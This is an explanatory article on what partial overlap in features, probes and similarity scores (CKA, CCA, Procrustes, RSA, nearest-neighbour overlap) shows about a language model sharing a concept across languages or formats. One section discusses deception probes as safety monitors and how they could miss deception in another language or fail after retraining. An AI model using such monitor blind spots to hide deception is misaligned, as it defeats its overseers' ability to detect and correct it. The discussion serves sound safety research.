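# How Much Overlap Shows That a Model Shares a Concept Across Contexts

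## What "the same concept" can mean inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers who look inside such models often report that a model uses a single concept in several settings, such as one idea of "opposite" for both English and French, or one idea of falsehood for both trivia questions and business emails. The evidence is usually partial. For example, 40 per cent of the internal units that respond in one setting may also respond in the other, or a detector built in one setting may work moderately well in the other. The conclusion this evidence supports depends on what "the same concept" means, and the phrase can refer to at least five different claims.

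*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that an observer can identify across instances or contexts. A context is the setting in which the concept appears, such as a language, a task, a subject domain or a prompt format. By this definition, a unit that works only in French prompts is at most the concept "opposite, in French", not the concept "opposite". The definition doesn't specify which part of the model has to stay the same across contexts.

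### Activations, features and probes

A user could ask a model for the opposite of "small" in English, or for the *contraire* of "petit" in French. The model splits either prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Within each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons process each token separately. The model computes its answer, "large" or "grand", from the last token's final activation.

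An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property is thought to vary, with prompts that ask for a synonym at one end, for example, and prompts that ask for an opposite at the other. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a dictionary, to break each activation into a few active features from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that learns to rebuild the activation itself, while a transcoder learns to reproduce what a block of neurons does to its input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace how Anthropic's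 model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They describe the computation as having three parts: an operation (opposite), an operand (small) and a language.

This work also uses probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. For example, a probe can be trained on activations from a few hundred prompts that ask for opposites and a few hundred that ask for synonyms, to find the weights that best separate the two groups. An intervention changes an activation while the model is running so that the researcher can see the effect on the output.

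### Five claims

Philosophers and neuroscientists drew some of the needed distinctions before language models existed. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review that literature in *Use and usability* and separate four things that may be true of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system uses it. Comparing two contexts requires further distinctions.

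The weakest claim, the read-out claim, is that a probe can read the property in both contexts. For example, a researcher trains one probe on English prompts and another from scratch on French prompts, and both distinguish opposites from synonyms. If the French probe did no better than chance, that would count against the claim but not quite refute it, because the activations may contain the information in a form that this probe cannot use. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity even though no linear classifier can extract it until the brain has processed them further. A researcher can make the claim refutable by specifying the kind of probe and the amount of data.

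The arrangement claim concerns the pattern that many inputs form together. In English, prompts about "small" and "tiny" may lie close together and far from prompts about "hot", and the French prompts may form the same pattern elsewhere in the space. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and related measures score how similar the two patterns are. The claim fails if the distances among English prompts match those among their translations no better than when the translations are paired with the prompts at random. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers must first decide which differences to ignore. They might count a rotated copy of a pattern as the same but not a stretched one. Patterns can also match well for reasons unrelated to the concept of interest. A layer that recorded only the query word would arrange English and French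 prompts alike but contain no information about whether the prompt asked for an opposite or a synonym.

A stricter claim is that the same direction or the same features are active in both contexts. We can test this direction claim by applying the English probe unchanged to French prompts, measuring the angle between the English and French directions, or counting the features the two prompts share. If the two directions are at right angles, or if translations share no more features than unrelated texts do, that is evidence against the direction claim, but the read-out claim could still be true. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that frozen probes were sensitive to changes in wording and numbering, and warns that the weaker transfer does not show that the information was absent.

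Two directions at right angles to each other may still represent the same concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that steer a model towards writing code. If "opposite" also has many directions, two searches could return different ones even if both used only English prompts. A convincing refutation of a shared concept would therefore show that a second batch of English prompts recovers the original English direction and that the French prompts do not.

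The causal claim is that the same components produce the output in both contexts, and only interventions can test it. If disabling a component changes the English answer but not the French one, the claim is false for that component. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "antonym" features in each language and put in "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. This is strong evidence, but the researchers had to apply the synonym features at six times their usual strength, and the effect set in at about four times in every language. The test therefore shows that a shared operation can drive the answer, but less about how much it does so at ordinary strength. The test also comes close to a criterion Harding gives in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, that a state representing a property must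 be able to misrepresent it. If a model's "opposite" state has the wrong value, the model should go on to process the prompt as though that value were right.

How well a probe can read information from a model's activations can be a poor guide to how much those activations affect the model's output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models to close nested brackets. In the harder versions of the task, a probe could still read the depth of nesting, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth, yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Removing the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further tests suggested that the attention head does use depth information to determine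 where to attend, so it would be too strong to call that information unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Replacing the activations of certain middle-layer tokens changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens.

The last claim, the behavioural one, is that the concept plays the same role in the model's outputs and actions across contexts. Matched questions can test this. If the model gives the opposites of a hundred English words but fails to give those of their French equivalents, the claim is false. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) treats whether a model has symbolic concepts as a question at this level, about what the system does and why, regardless of how the concepts are stored.

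Two networks can behave identically and still have different hidden activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows why with a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network turns an input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x and then into an output y = W₂h. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the two changes cancel. Every output stays the same, but every hidden activation becomes Qh. The task leaves so much freedom that the researchers could make the hidden activations of a set of items trace the outline of an elephant. Networks that must keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom, and their activations have to reflect the structure of the task. The result compares two networks, whereas two contexts in one model pass through the same weights, so their activations can differ in this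 way only where later layers treat the two contexts separately.

### An invented model

Suppose a model answers requests for opposites and synonyms in English and French, and one of its layers holds three numbers. The model could be built in several ways.

In the first design, English prompts set the first number to +1 for "opposite" and −1 for "synonym". French prompts do the same with the second number, and the third stays at zero. Later layers contain an English part that reads the first number and a French part that reads the second. The model answers every prompt correctly. The English and French directions are at right angles, so an English probe gives every French prompt the same score.

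The second design adds a copy by also setting the third number to +1 or −1 in both languages, but no later layer uses that number. The English direction is now (1, 0, 1) and the French direction is (0, 1, 1), so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.5. An English probe sorts the French prompts perfectly, but setting the third number to zero changes no answer.

In the third design, both languages use only the third number, and the same component reads it for both. A fault in the French output layers then swaps the results, so a French request for an opposite produces a synonym.

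| Claim | Separate numbers | Shared copy that nothing reads | Shared number, French output swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out | holds | holds | holds |
| Arrangement | holds | holds | holds |
| Direction | fails (cosine 0) | holds in part (cosine 0.5) | holds (cosine 1) |
| Causal | fails | fails | holds |
| Behavioural | holds | holds | fails |

Real models are closer to the second design than one might expect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied "antonym" and six other relations in four models, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in a second language such as French, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ranked each model's attention heads twice, once by how much a head's output raised the probability of the right answer when transplanted into a scrambled prompt, and once by how well a head's outputs grouped prompts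 by relation regardless of format. In every model, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the top-twenty lists shared at most four.

The heads that caused the answer did so across formats, so the causal claim holds for them. The direction claim fails for their output, because the vectors they wrote for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. These vectors also had different effects when added to a prompt that mixed antonym examples with translation examples. For the query "salty", the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead raised the probability of fragments of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever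 prompts they came from. Those heads can therefore affect the answer, though their vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

This seems to conflict with the finding that English features worked in French inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the two studies used different models and units, and the sharpest split Opiełka and colleagues found was between question types, which Lindsey and colleagues did not vary.

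### What a score of 0.4 leaves out

In the "opposite of small" study, Lindsey and colleagues labelled some groups of features multilingual. Of the 27 features in those groups, 20 (0.74) were active in all three languages, but only 10 (0.37) appeared in all three of the pruned graphs, which keep the features with the most influence on the answer. The higher fraction bears on the direction claim, and the lower one is closer to the causal claim. Neither is an estimate of how much of the model's processing the languages share, because the researchers had already selected these groups as multilingual. Overlap also varied by layer in the same study, with features near the beginning and end of the model mostly specific to one language and those in the middle much less so.

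Once the claim is fixed, interpreting a score still requires a chance level and a ceiling, which is the highest score expected if the concept were fully shared, given noise and the data. Suppose an English paragraph and its French translation have a feature overlap of 0.4. If unrelated paragraphs already score 0.35 and two English paraphrases score 0.9, the translation is only about 9 per cent of the way from chance to the ceiling (0.05 out of 0.55). If unrelated paragraphs score 0.05 and paraphrases score 0.5, the same 0.4 is 78 per cent of the way. The chance level also depends on the measure. A cosine of 0.4 between two directions in a 4,000-dimensional space would be far above chance, because random directions there rarely have a cosine more than a few hundredths from zero. But an AUROC of 0.4 would be worse than guessing, because AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random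 positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Public summaries tend to drop these reference points. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The two proportions could be 2 and 5 per cent, or 30 and 65 per cent. The technical paper does compare translations with unrelated paragraphs. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that the overlap between translations grows with the length of the text, so no single number describes the overlap for a given model and pair of languages.

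### Monitors that leave home

These distinctions matter in practice because developers want to use probes as safety monitors. A team might train a deception probe on English questions and answers, then rely on it while the model writes software or negotiates in Chinese. Barez and colleagues say that one of the main reasons to study mechanisms is to get safety guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs, and they caution that an intervention may work in one setting and fail in another. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that internal structure and behaviour diverge especially when inputs differ from the training data, as a monitor's inputs may well do.

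Such a monitor works only if the direction claim holds for the specific direction it uses. The read-out claim is not enough, because the activations may contain clear signs of deception in Chinese along a direction that the English probe ignores, and the monitor would miss them. Evidence that the model deceives equally well in both languages does not help either. A team that wants to prevent deception by deleting the direction also needs the causal claim.

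In the second invented design, a monitor that reads the third number, a copy the rest of the model never uses, would pass every transfer test. But because nothing in the model depends on that copy, further training could erase it without making any correct answer wrong. The monitor would then fail, even though the model's behaviour stayed the same.

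## Measures that compare whole sets of activations

The arrangement claim is that two contexts lay out the same inputs in the same pattern. Testing it requires a measure of how similar the two patterns are. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than thirty such measures. Researchers mostly report five of them, which can produce very different scores for the same activations.

All five measures start from the same data. A researcher runs n English prompts and their French translations through a model and records one activation, a list of p numbers, for each prompt. The English activations form a table X with n rows and p columns. The French activations form a table Y of the same size, in which row i comes from the translation of the prompt behind row i of X. For most measures, the researcher then centres the tables by subtracting each column's average from the entries in that column.

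Researchers designed most of these measures to compare two networks that receive the same inputs. The order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary, so such a measure can reasonably ignore a rotation of one network's activations. But a rotation between two languages inside one model is a real difference. CKA gives the first invented model above a perfect score of 1, even though its English probe fails on French.

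### How the five scores work

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of the English numbers that match weighted sums of the French numbers. It chooses weights w and v that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across prompts:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

CCA then finds a second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Because the weights can undo any invertible linear map (any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that loses no information), applying such a map to the activations doesn't change the score. CCA also counts directions in which activations barely vary as much as those in which they vary a lot, which makes it sensitive to noise in the low-variance directions. SVCCA tries to fix this by dropping the lowest-variance directions first, and PWCCA by giving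 them less weight.

Linear CKA became popular through Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. For centred tables, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of prompts i and j, of (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ). It is large when the pairs with large dot products in English also have large dot products in French. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA ignores rotations (including reflections), a shift of all points together, and a rescaling of all points by one factor. It does not ignore stretching along a single direction, and it is most sensitive to the directions with the highest variance.

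Procrustes distance rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a table's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes. If the researcher first centres both tables and scales them to length 1, shifts and overall scale don't affect the measure either, and d² runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. A mismatch adds to d² roughly in proportion to the variance it involves.

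Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain recordings. It lists the distances between all pairs of prompts in each context and correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

RSA = rank correlation of dist(xᵢ, xⱼ) with dist(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs i < j

With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, RSA is unaffected by rotations, shifts and overall rescaling. A common alternative is to correlate the p numbers of one activation with those of another. RSA then changes under rotation, because correlation subtracts the average of each activation's own numbers, and this average depends on the axes. Since RSA uses ranks, it is most sensitive to changes in the order of pairs by distance, and it gives far-apart pairs as much weight as close ones.

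Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) considers only the closest points. For each prompt, it finds the k nearest other prompts in English and in French and counts how many appear in both sets:

mKNN = average over i of |Nₖ(xᵢ) ∩ Nₖ(yᵢ)| / k

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap does not change under rotation, overall rescaling or any distortion that leaves each point's neighbours the same. Shifting all the points can change it with cosine similarity but not with Euclidean distance. It is most sensitive to small movements that swap close neighbours. The Jaccard version divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct points in the two neighbour sets combined, instead of by k, so a score of 0.5 for every prompt becomes 0.33.

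Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used mKNN to argue that image models and language models are growing more alike. With CKA, they found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it also measures how far apart unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Their highest mKNN score between images and text was about 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is a strong match where the remaining gap is noise, or a poor match.

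### Five words on a line

Suppose that a layer holds a single number and that five words and their French translations have these values:

| Word | English | French | Nearest in English | Nearest in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0 | 1 | tiny | warm |
| tiny | 1 | 4 | small | hot |
| hot | 3 | 3 | warm | tiny |
| warm | 4 | 0 | hot | small |
| Tuesday | 22 | 22 | warm | tiny |

No word has the same nearest neighbour in both languages, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0.

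The first step in computing CKA is to subtract the average, which is 6 in both languages. This leaves −6, −5, −3, −2 and 16 for English, and −5, −2, −3, −6 and 16 for French. Multiplying each English value by the French value for the same word and adding the products gives 30 + 10 + 9 + 12 + 256 = 317. The squared values in each list add up to 330. With one number per word, CKA is the squared correlation, 317² / (330 × 330) = 0.92.

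"Tuesday" contributes 256 of the 317 in the sum of products. Without it, the averages are 2, the sum of products is −3 and the sums of squares are 10, so CKA is 9/100.

| Measure | All five words | Without "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Procrustes d² (0 is a perfect fit, 2 the worst) | 0.08 | 1.40 |
| RSA (rank correlation of distances) | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 0 | 0 |

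Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. CKA is high, at 0.92, because the layer separates a weekday from four adjectives in both languages. mKNN is 0 because the layer groups the adjectives by meaning in English but not in French. The high CKA therefore does not show that the model shares the concept of size across the two languages.

The mKNN result also depends on k. With k = 2 it rises to 0.6, and with k = 4 it must be 1, because every other word is then a neighbour. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that mKNN always reaches 1 as k approaches the size of the set. Huh and colleagues had reported a link between a language model's ability and its match with image models, and the 2026 paper found that this link weakens when each item has more candidate neighbours.

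Matching neighbours do not imply matching distances either. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues in which models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), even agreement on neighbours at every k establishes only that the distances from each point to the others are in the same order, provided that there are no ties. A claim based on mKNN should therefore be limited to neighbours at a stated k.

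### More dimensions than prompts

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of the activations. Such maps need not change a network's outputs, as Braun and colleagues' example showed, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property is useless when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Suppose tables X and Z each have n linearly independent rows and p columns, where p is at least n. Adding p − n suitable rows to each gives square, invertible tables X′ and Z′. The map A = X′⁻¹Z′ is then invertible, and XA = Z. The measure must therefore give X and Z the same score against any third table, whatever X and Z contain. A regression with more unknowns than equations fits any data perfectly for the same reason.

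Studies of concepts in language models can easily have too few prompts for CCA to be informative. With 500 prompts and activations of 4,000 numbers, CCA would give a perfect score for the match between English and French, and also for the match between English and random noise. Reducing the activations to a few dozen dimensions first avoids the problem, but the score then depends on which dimensions the researcher kept.

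Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction carries information. Networks trained by gradient descent learn first along the directions where inputs vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores scale gives two networks that match only in these directions the same score as two that match only in the lowest-variance directions.

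"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten image networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the paper used each measure to pick the most similar layer of another, and counted how often that was the corresponding layer. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the versions of CCA between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent.

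This result did much to make CKA the default measure, but it does not fully carry over to language models. The same paper's appendix repeats the test on ten translation models that use the transformer architecture, as language models do. With activations from about 75,000 tokens, far more than the number of dimensions, every measure did reasonably well. The mean squared CCA correlation beat linear CKA at three of the four points tested within each layer, scoring 95.2 per cent against 73.6 per cent at the layer's final output, for example. CCA is therefore a serious option for language models when there is enough data.

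### Moving some of the points

CKA can also fall to almost nothing when a probe would notice no change. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy of itself in which they had moved some of the points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖mean of S‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

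where S is the set of points that stayed in place, ρ is the fraction of points in S, and D is the effective number of dimensions. D is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and p if it is spread evenly over all p.

Suppose a layer's English activations have 25 equally strong directions, one of which separates true statements from an equal number of false ones. In French, the layout is the same except that the two groups are much further apart. Here ρ is one half, so the first factor is 1. √D is 5, and the second factor is 0.04 because the separating direction accounts for one twenty-fifth of the English variance. CKA falls towards 0.2, yet the English probe would still sort every French statement correctly.

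Davari and colleagues found such drops in practice. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, although no point had moved relative to the others in its cube. They then took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved part of its activations in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA dropped to near 0, while a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90 per cent of both versions correctly. Moving one point out of 10,000 also reduced CKA greatly, though it had to move further.

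In another experiment, they retrained a network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores between its layers they chose, including one that resembled a Christmas tree when charted. They could make all the layers look alike, or all look different, while accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to no lower than 85.4.

The researchers made most of these changes on purpose, and they write that many applications may never encounter some of them. But contexts could plausibly differ by a shift of one group relative to another. French statements might differ from English ones in this way if the model represented truth more strongly in one language. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence against a shared direction. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) goes too far when it calls a low CKA "definitive evidence" that the relations among inputs have fundamentally changed, because one distant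 point can be enough to make CKA low.

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, repeated the two-cube test with measures that compare each point only with its neighbours. As the groups moved apart, CKA fell, while the neighbour-based scores settled at a constant, higher level. Neighbour-based measures are therefore a useful check on a low CKA, but they would not detect the change in separation, even if that were what the researcher cared about.

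### High-variance and outlier dimensions

Kornblith and colleagues show why a few directions can determine CKA by rewriting it in terms of principal components, the directions along which each table varies most:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of X along its i-th component and uᵢ is the pattern of that component across prompts, while μⱼ and vⱼ are the corresponding quantities for Y. The formula weights each match between two components, (uᵢ·vⱼ)², in proportion to the product of their variances. The mean squared CCA correlation uses the same matches without the weights.

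For example, suppose that activations in both languages have 100 components, one with variance 100 and 99 with variance 1, and the languages share only the large component. CKA is 100² / (100² + 99) = 0.99. The mean squared CCA correlation is 1/100 = 0.01, because one component in 100 matches. The corresponding Procrustes similarity, 1 − d²/2, is 100/199 = 0.50, which is the shared component's fraction of the variance. All three calculations are correct, so a researcher could report almost complete overlap, almost none or half from the same activations.

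Language models have dimensions that could dominate in this way. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found outlier dimensions, which take extreme values for most inputs, in the last layer of many modern models. It traced them to a simple heuristic of predicting frequent words regardless of context. A similarity score that depends mainly on such dimensions might therefore reflect how strongly the two contexts favour common words, much more than whether they share the concept under study. The paper did not measure how much these dimensions change CKA or cosine similarity.

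An outlier dimension can make unrelated activations look similar under cosine similarity, because people usually compute it without centring. For example, two unrelated tokens might each have an activation of 4,000 numbers, where one number is 100 for both tokens and the rest are +1 or −1 at random. The random parts roughly cancel in the dot product, so the cosine is about 10,000 / 13,999, or 0.71. Subtracting the average activation first brings it close to 0. CKA centres the data, so the same constant would not affect it. An outlier dimension affects CKA only to the extent that its value varies between prompts.

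Some researchers clean the data first, as Huh and colleagues did when they cut off activation values above the 95th percentile before looking for neighbours, because transformers are known to develop outliers. A simple check is to recompute the score without the few largest components, and again without the few most extreme prompts, as with "Tuesday" above. If the score drops sharply, the claim should cover only the components or prompts that were removed.

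The choice between cosine and CKA can reverse a finding. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared how the code model CodeLlama-7B represents 164 problems written in different programming languages. Python seemed unusually similar to the other languages when measured by the cosine of activations averaged over all tokens, and differences in length explained much of the pattern. When measured by CKA on the individual tokens, Python was less similar to the other languages than they were to one another, and the estimated effect of length changed from +0.86 to −0.37.

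The paper attributes the reversal to the way averaging over tokens favours Python's compact code. This may be right, but the reversal is hard to reconcile with the length effect of +0.51 that the paper reports for another measure, the RV coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA and the RV coefficient are equivalent, so they should agree on the same centred data. Some of the reversal may therefore come from how the researchers prepared the data, and reports of any of these scores should state the centring and averaging used.

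### Testing the measures against behaviour

Since the measures disagree, researchers have tried to find out which ones respond to the differences that matter. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it does not respond to changes that have no such effect.

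One test of specificity compared copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer in the first copy. Differences due to chance therefore exceeded even the large differences between layers. CKA could distinguish the two kinds of difference, and so could Procrustes distance, though less well.

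Researchers tested sensitivity by deleting principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two copies of the model with different starting weights. They also tracked how accurately a probe could tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy began at 80 per cent, where guessing gives 50. PWCCA detected the change after about 55 per cent of the components had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 75 per cent. Procrustes detected it after about 85 per cent had been deleted, when accuracy was 70 per cent, and CKA after 97 per cent, when accuracy was 63 per cent. CKA can therefore stay high even after a layer has lost much of the information a probe relies on.

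They then turned both requirements into one test. They collected networks that differed in some respect, took the best performer as a reference, and used rank correlation to check whether networks further from the reference by a given measure also differed more from it in performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the networks by distance from the reference gave the same order as ranking them by difference in performance.

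| What differed between networks | Performance compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Probe on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in later training | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds in both stages of training | Questions involving antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
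| Seeds in both stages of training | Questions involving numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it was never far behind the best measure. Its average over the language tests was only slightly higher than the others, at 0.58 compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, so the main reason to prefer it is its consistency. The last two rows matter more for anyone who studies concepts. Some networks handled antonyms much better than others, and none of the measures identified which ones.

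*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and broader benchmark, produced a different ranking. It covered 24 measures and six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Two tests compared similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four used networks that should differ by design. In one, the researchers trained some networks on data with a planted hint that gave away the answer and others on data where the hint was useless, then checked whether each measure could separate the groups.

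No measure was best for every type of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs (data about networks of linked items). Islam and colleagues reran the tests on a smaller set of models and again found CKA best for language. But a measure can rank first overall and still do poorly on individual tests. In one set of results for BERT, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06. CKA also scored only 0.38 out of 1 at separating networks by their reliance on planted hints, while the Jaccard version of neighbour overlap scored 0.64.

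The *ReSi* language models were also small, the largest having 1.7 billion parameters, and the tests used only the last layer. More importantly, both benchmarks compare different networks on the same inputs, so neither tests whether a measure can detect whether one model uses the same concept in two languages. Until such a test exists, a good rank in these benchmarks justifies including a measure but not relying on it alone.

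Researchers already commonly report several measures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for example, compares 14 language models mainly by linear CKA and uses SVCCA and neighbour overlap (k = 5) as checks. These checks are most useful when the researcher says beforehand what a disagreement between the measures would mean. High CKA with low mKNN suggests that the contexts share a coarse division of the inputs but differ in the details. Low CKA with high mKNN suggests that they share local groups, but that the distances between those groups differ.

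In all of these measures, information about the concept comes only from the choice of prompts. The measures also use neither interventions nor model outputs, so they can't provide direct evidence for the causal and behavioural claims. The table assumes centred data for every measure except cosine similarity.

| Measure | What it ignores | Claim it can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, and shifts | Read-out, if there are many more prompts than dimensions and the matched sums track the concept |
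| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, overall rescaling | Arrangement, mainly along high-variance directions |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation and shift; also overall scale if both tables have length 1 | Arrangement; also direction, if the researcher leaves out the rotation step |
| RSA with Euclidean distance and ranks | Rotation, shift, overall rescaling, and any change that keeps the order of distances | Arrangement, as an ordering of distances |
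| mKNN | Rotation, overall rescaling, and any change that keeps each point's k nearest neighbours | Arrangement, among close neighbours only |
| Cosine similarity of paired activations | The length of each activation | Direction, weakly, and only after subtracting the average activation |

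## Finding the score that would arise by chance

Unrelated activations rarely get a similarity score of zero, and their linear CKA can be as high as 0.8. Suppose a researcher fills the English and French tables with random numbers, independent of each other and equally variable in every column. With n inputs and activations of d numbers, the expected score is roughly

chance level of CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

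For a layer of 4,096 numbers, the CKA expected by chance is 0.80 with 1,024 inputs and 0.09 with 40,960. A reader who doesn't know the layer size and the number of inputs therefore can't tell whether a reported CKA of 0.5 is far above chance or below it.

### Why random activations score above zero

The numerator of CKA, the sum of (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ), includes pairs where i and j are the same input. For two different inputs, random activations have positive dot products about as often as negative ones, so these terms roughly cancel. But the dot product of an activation with itself is its squared length, which is always positive. If every number in the activations has variance 1, the squared length is about d, and the n self-pairs add nd² to the numerator. The denominator contains the same nd² plus about n²d from the pairs of different inputs. Dividing nd² by nd² + n²d gives d/(n + d).

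Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use a version of the formula that also covers tables of different widths. They compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. By their formula, the chance level rises from 0.07 for the narrowest of these tables to 0.71 for the widest.

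In the same paper, Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people who had looked at the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that the network's activation for each picture was paired with the brain response to a different one. CKA fell only slightly for the brain scans (fMRI) and not at all for the magnetic recordings (MEG). Without the shuffle, a researcher could have reported a similarity between network and brain that had almost nothing to do with the pictures.

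Width also inflates the score when the relation is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this for two sets of activations that share part of their signal. As the activations get wider with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1, however weak the true match. A larger model can therefore appear to match another model better only because its layers are wider.

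Debiased CKA leaves out the self-pairs and corrects for the small effect of centring, so its average over all possible shuffles is exactly zero, though individual scores can be slightly negative. In the brain data, it was about zero for shuffled recordings and slightly positive for correctly matched scans of some visual areas. It also reproduced the finding from earlier research that early visual areas resemble early network layers. For a single pair of layers chosen in advance, debiased CKA is usually the simplest correction.

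Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level that doesn't depend on width. If the French neighbours of a prompt are a random choice from the other n − 1 prompts, each English neighbour has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among them, so the expected overlap is

chance level of mKNN = k / (n − 1)

With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the score expected by chance is 0.0098, whether the layer has 100 numbers or 10,000. Gröger and colleagues found in simulations that the chance level of RSA also stays near zero as layers get wider, while the chance level of Procrustes similarity rises, like that of CKA.

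### Effective dimensions

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level of CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles of a given set of activations:

average shuffled CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1), where D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

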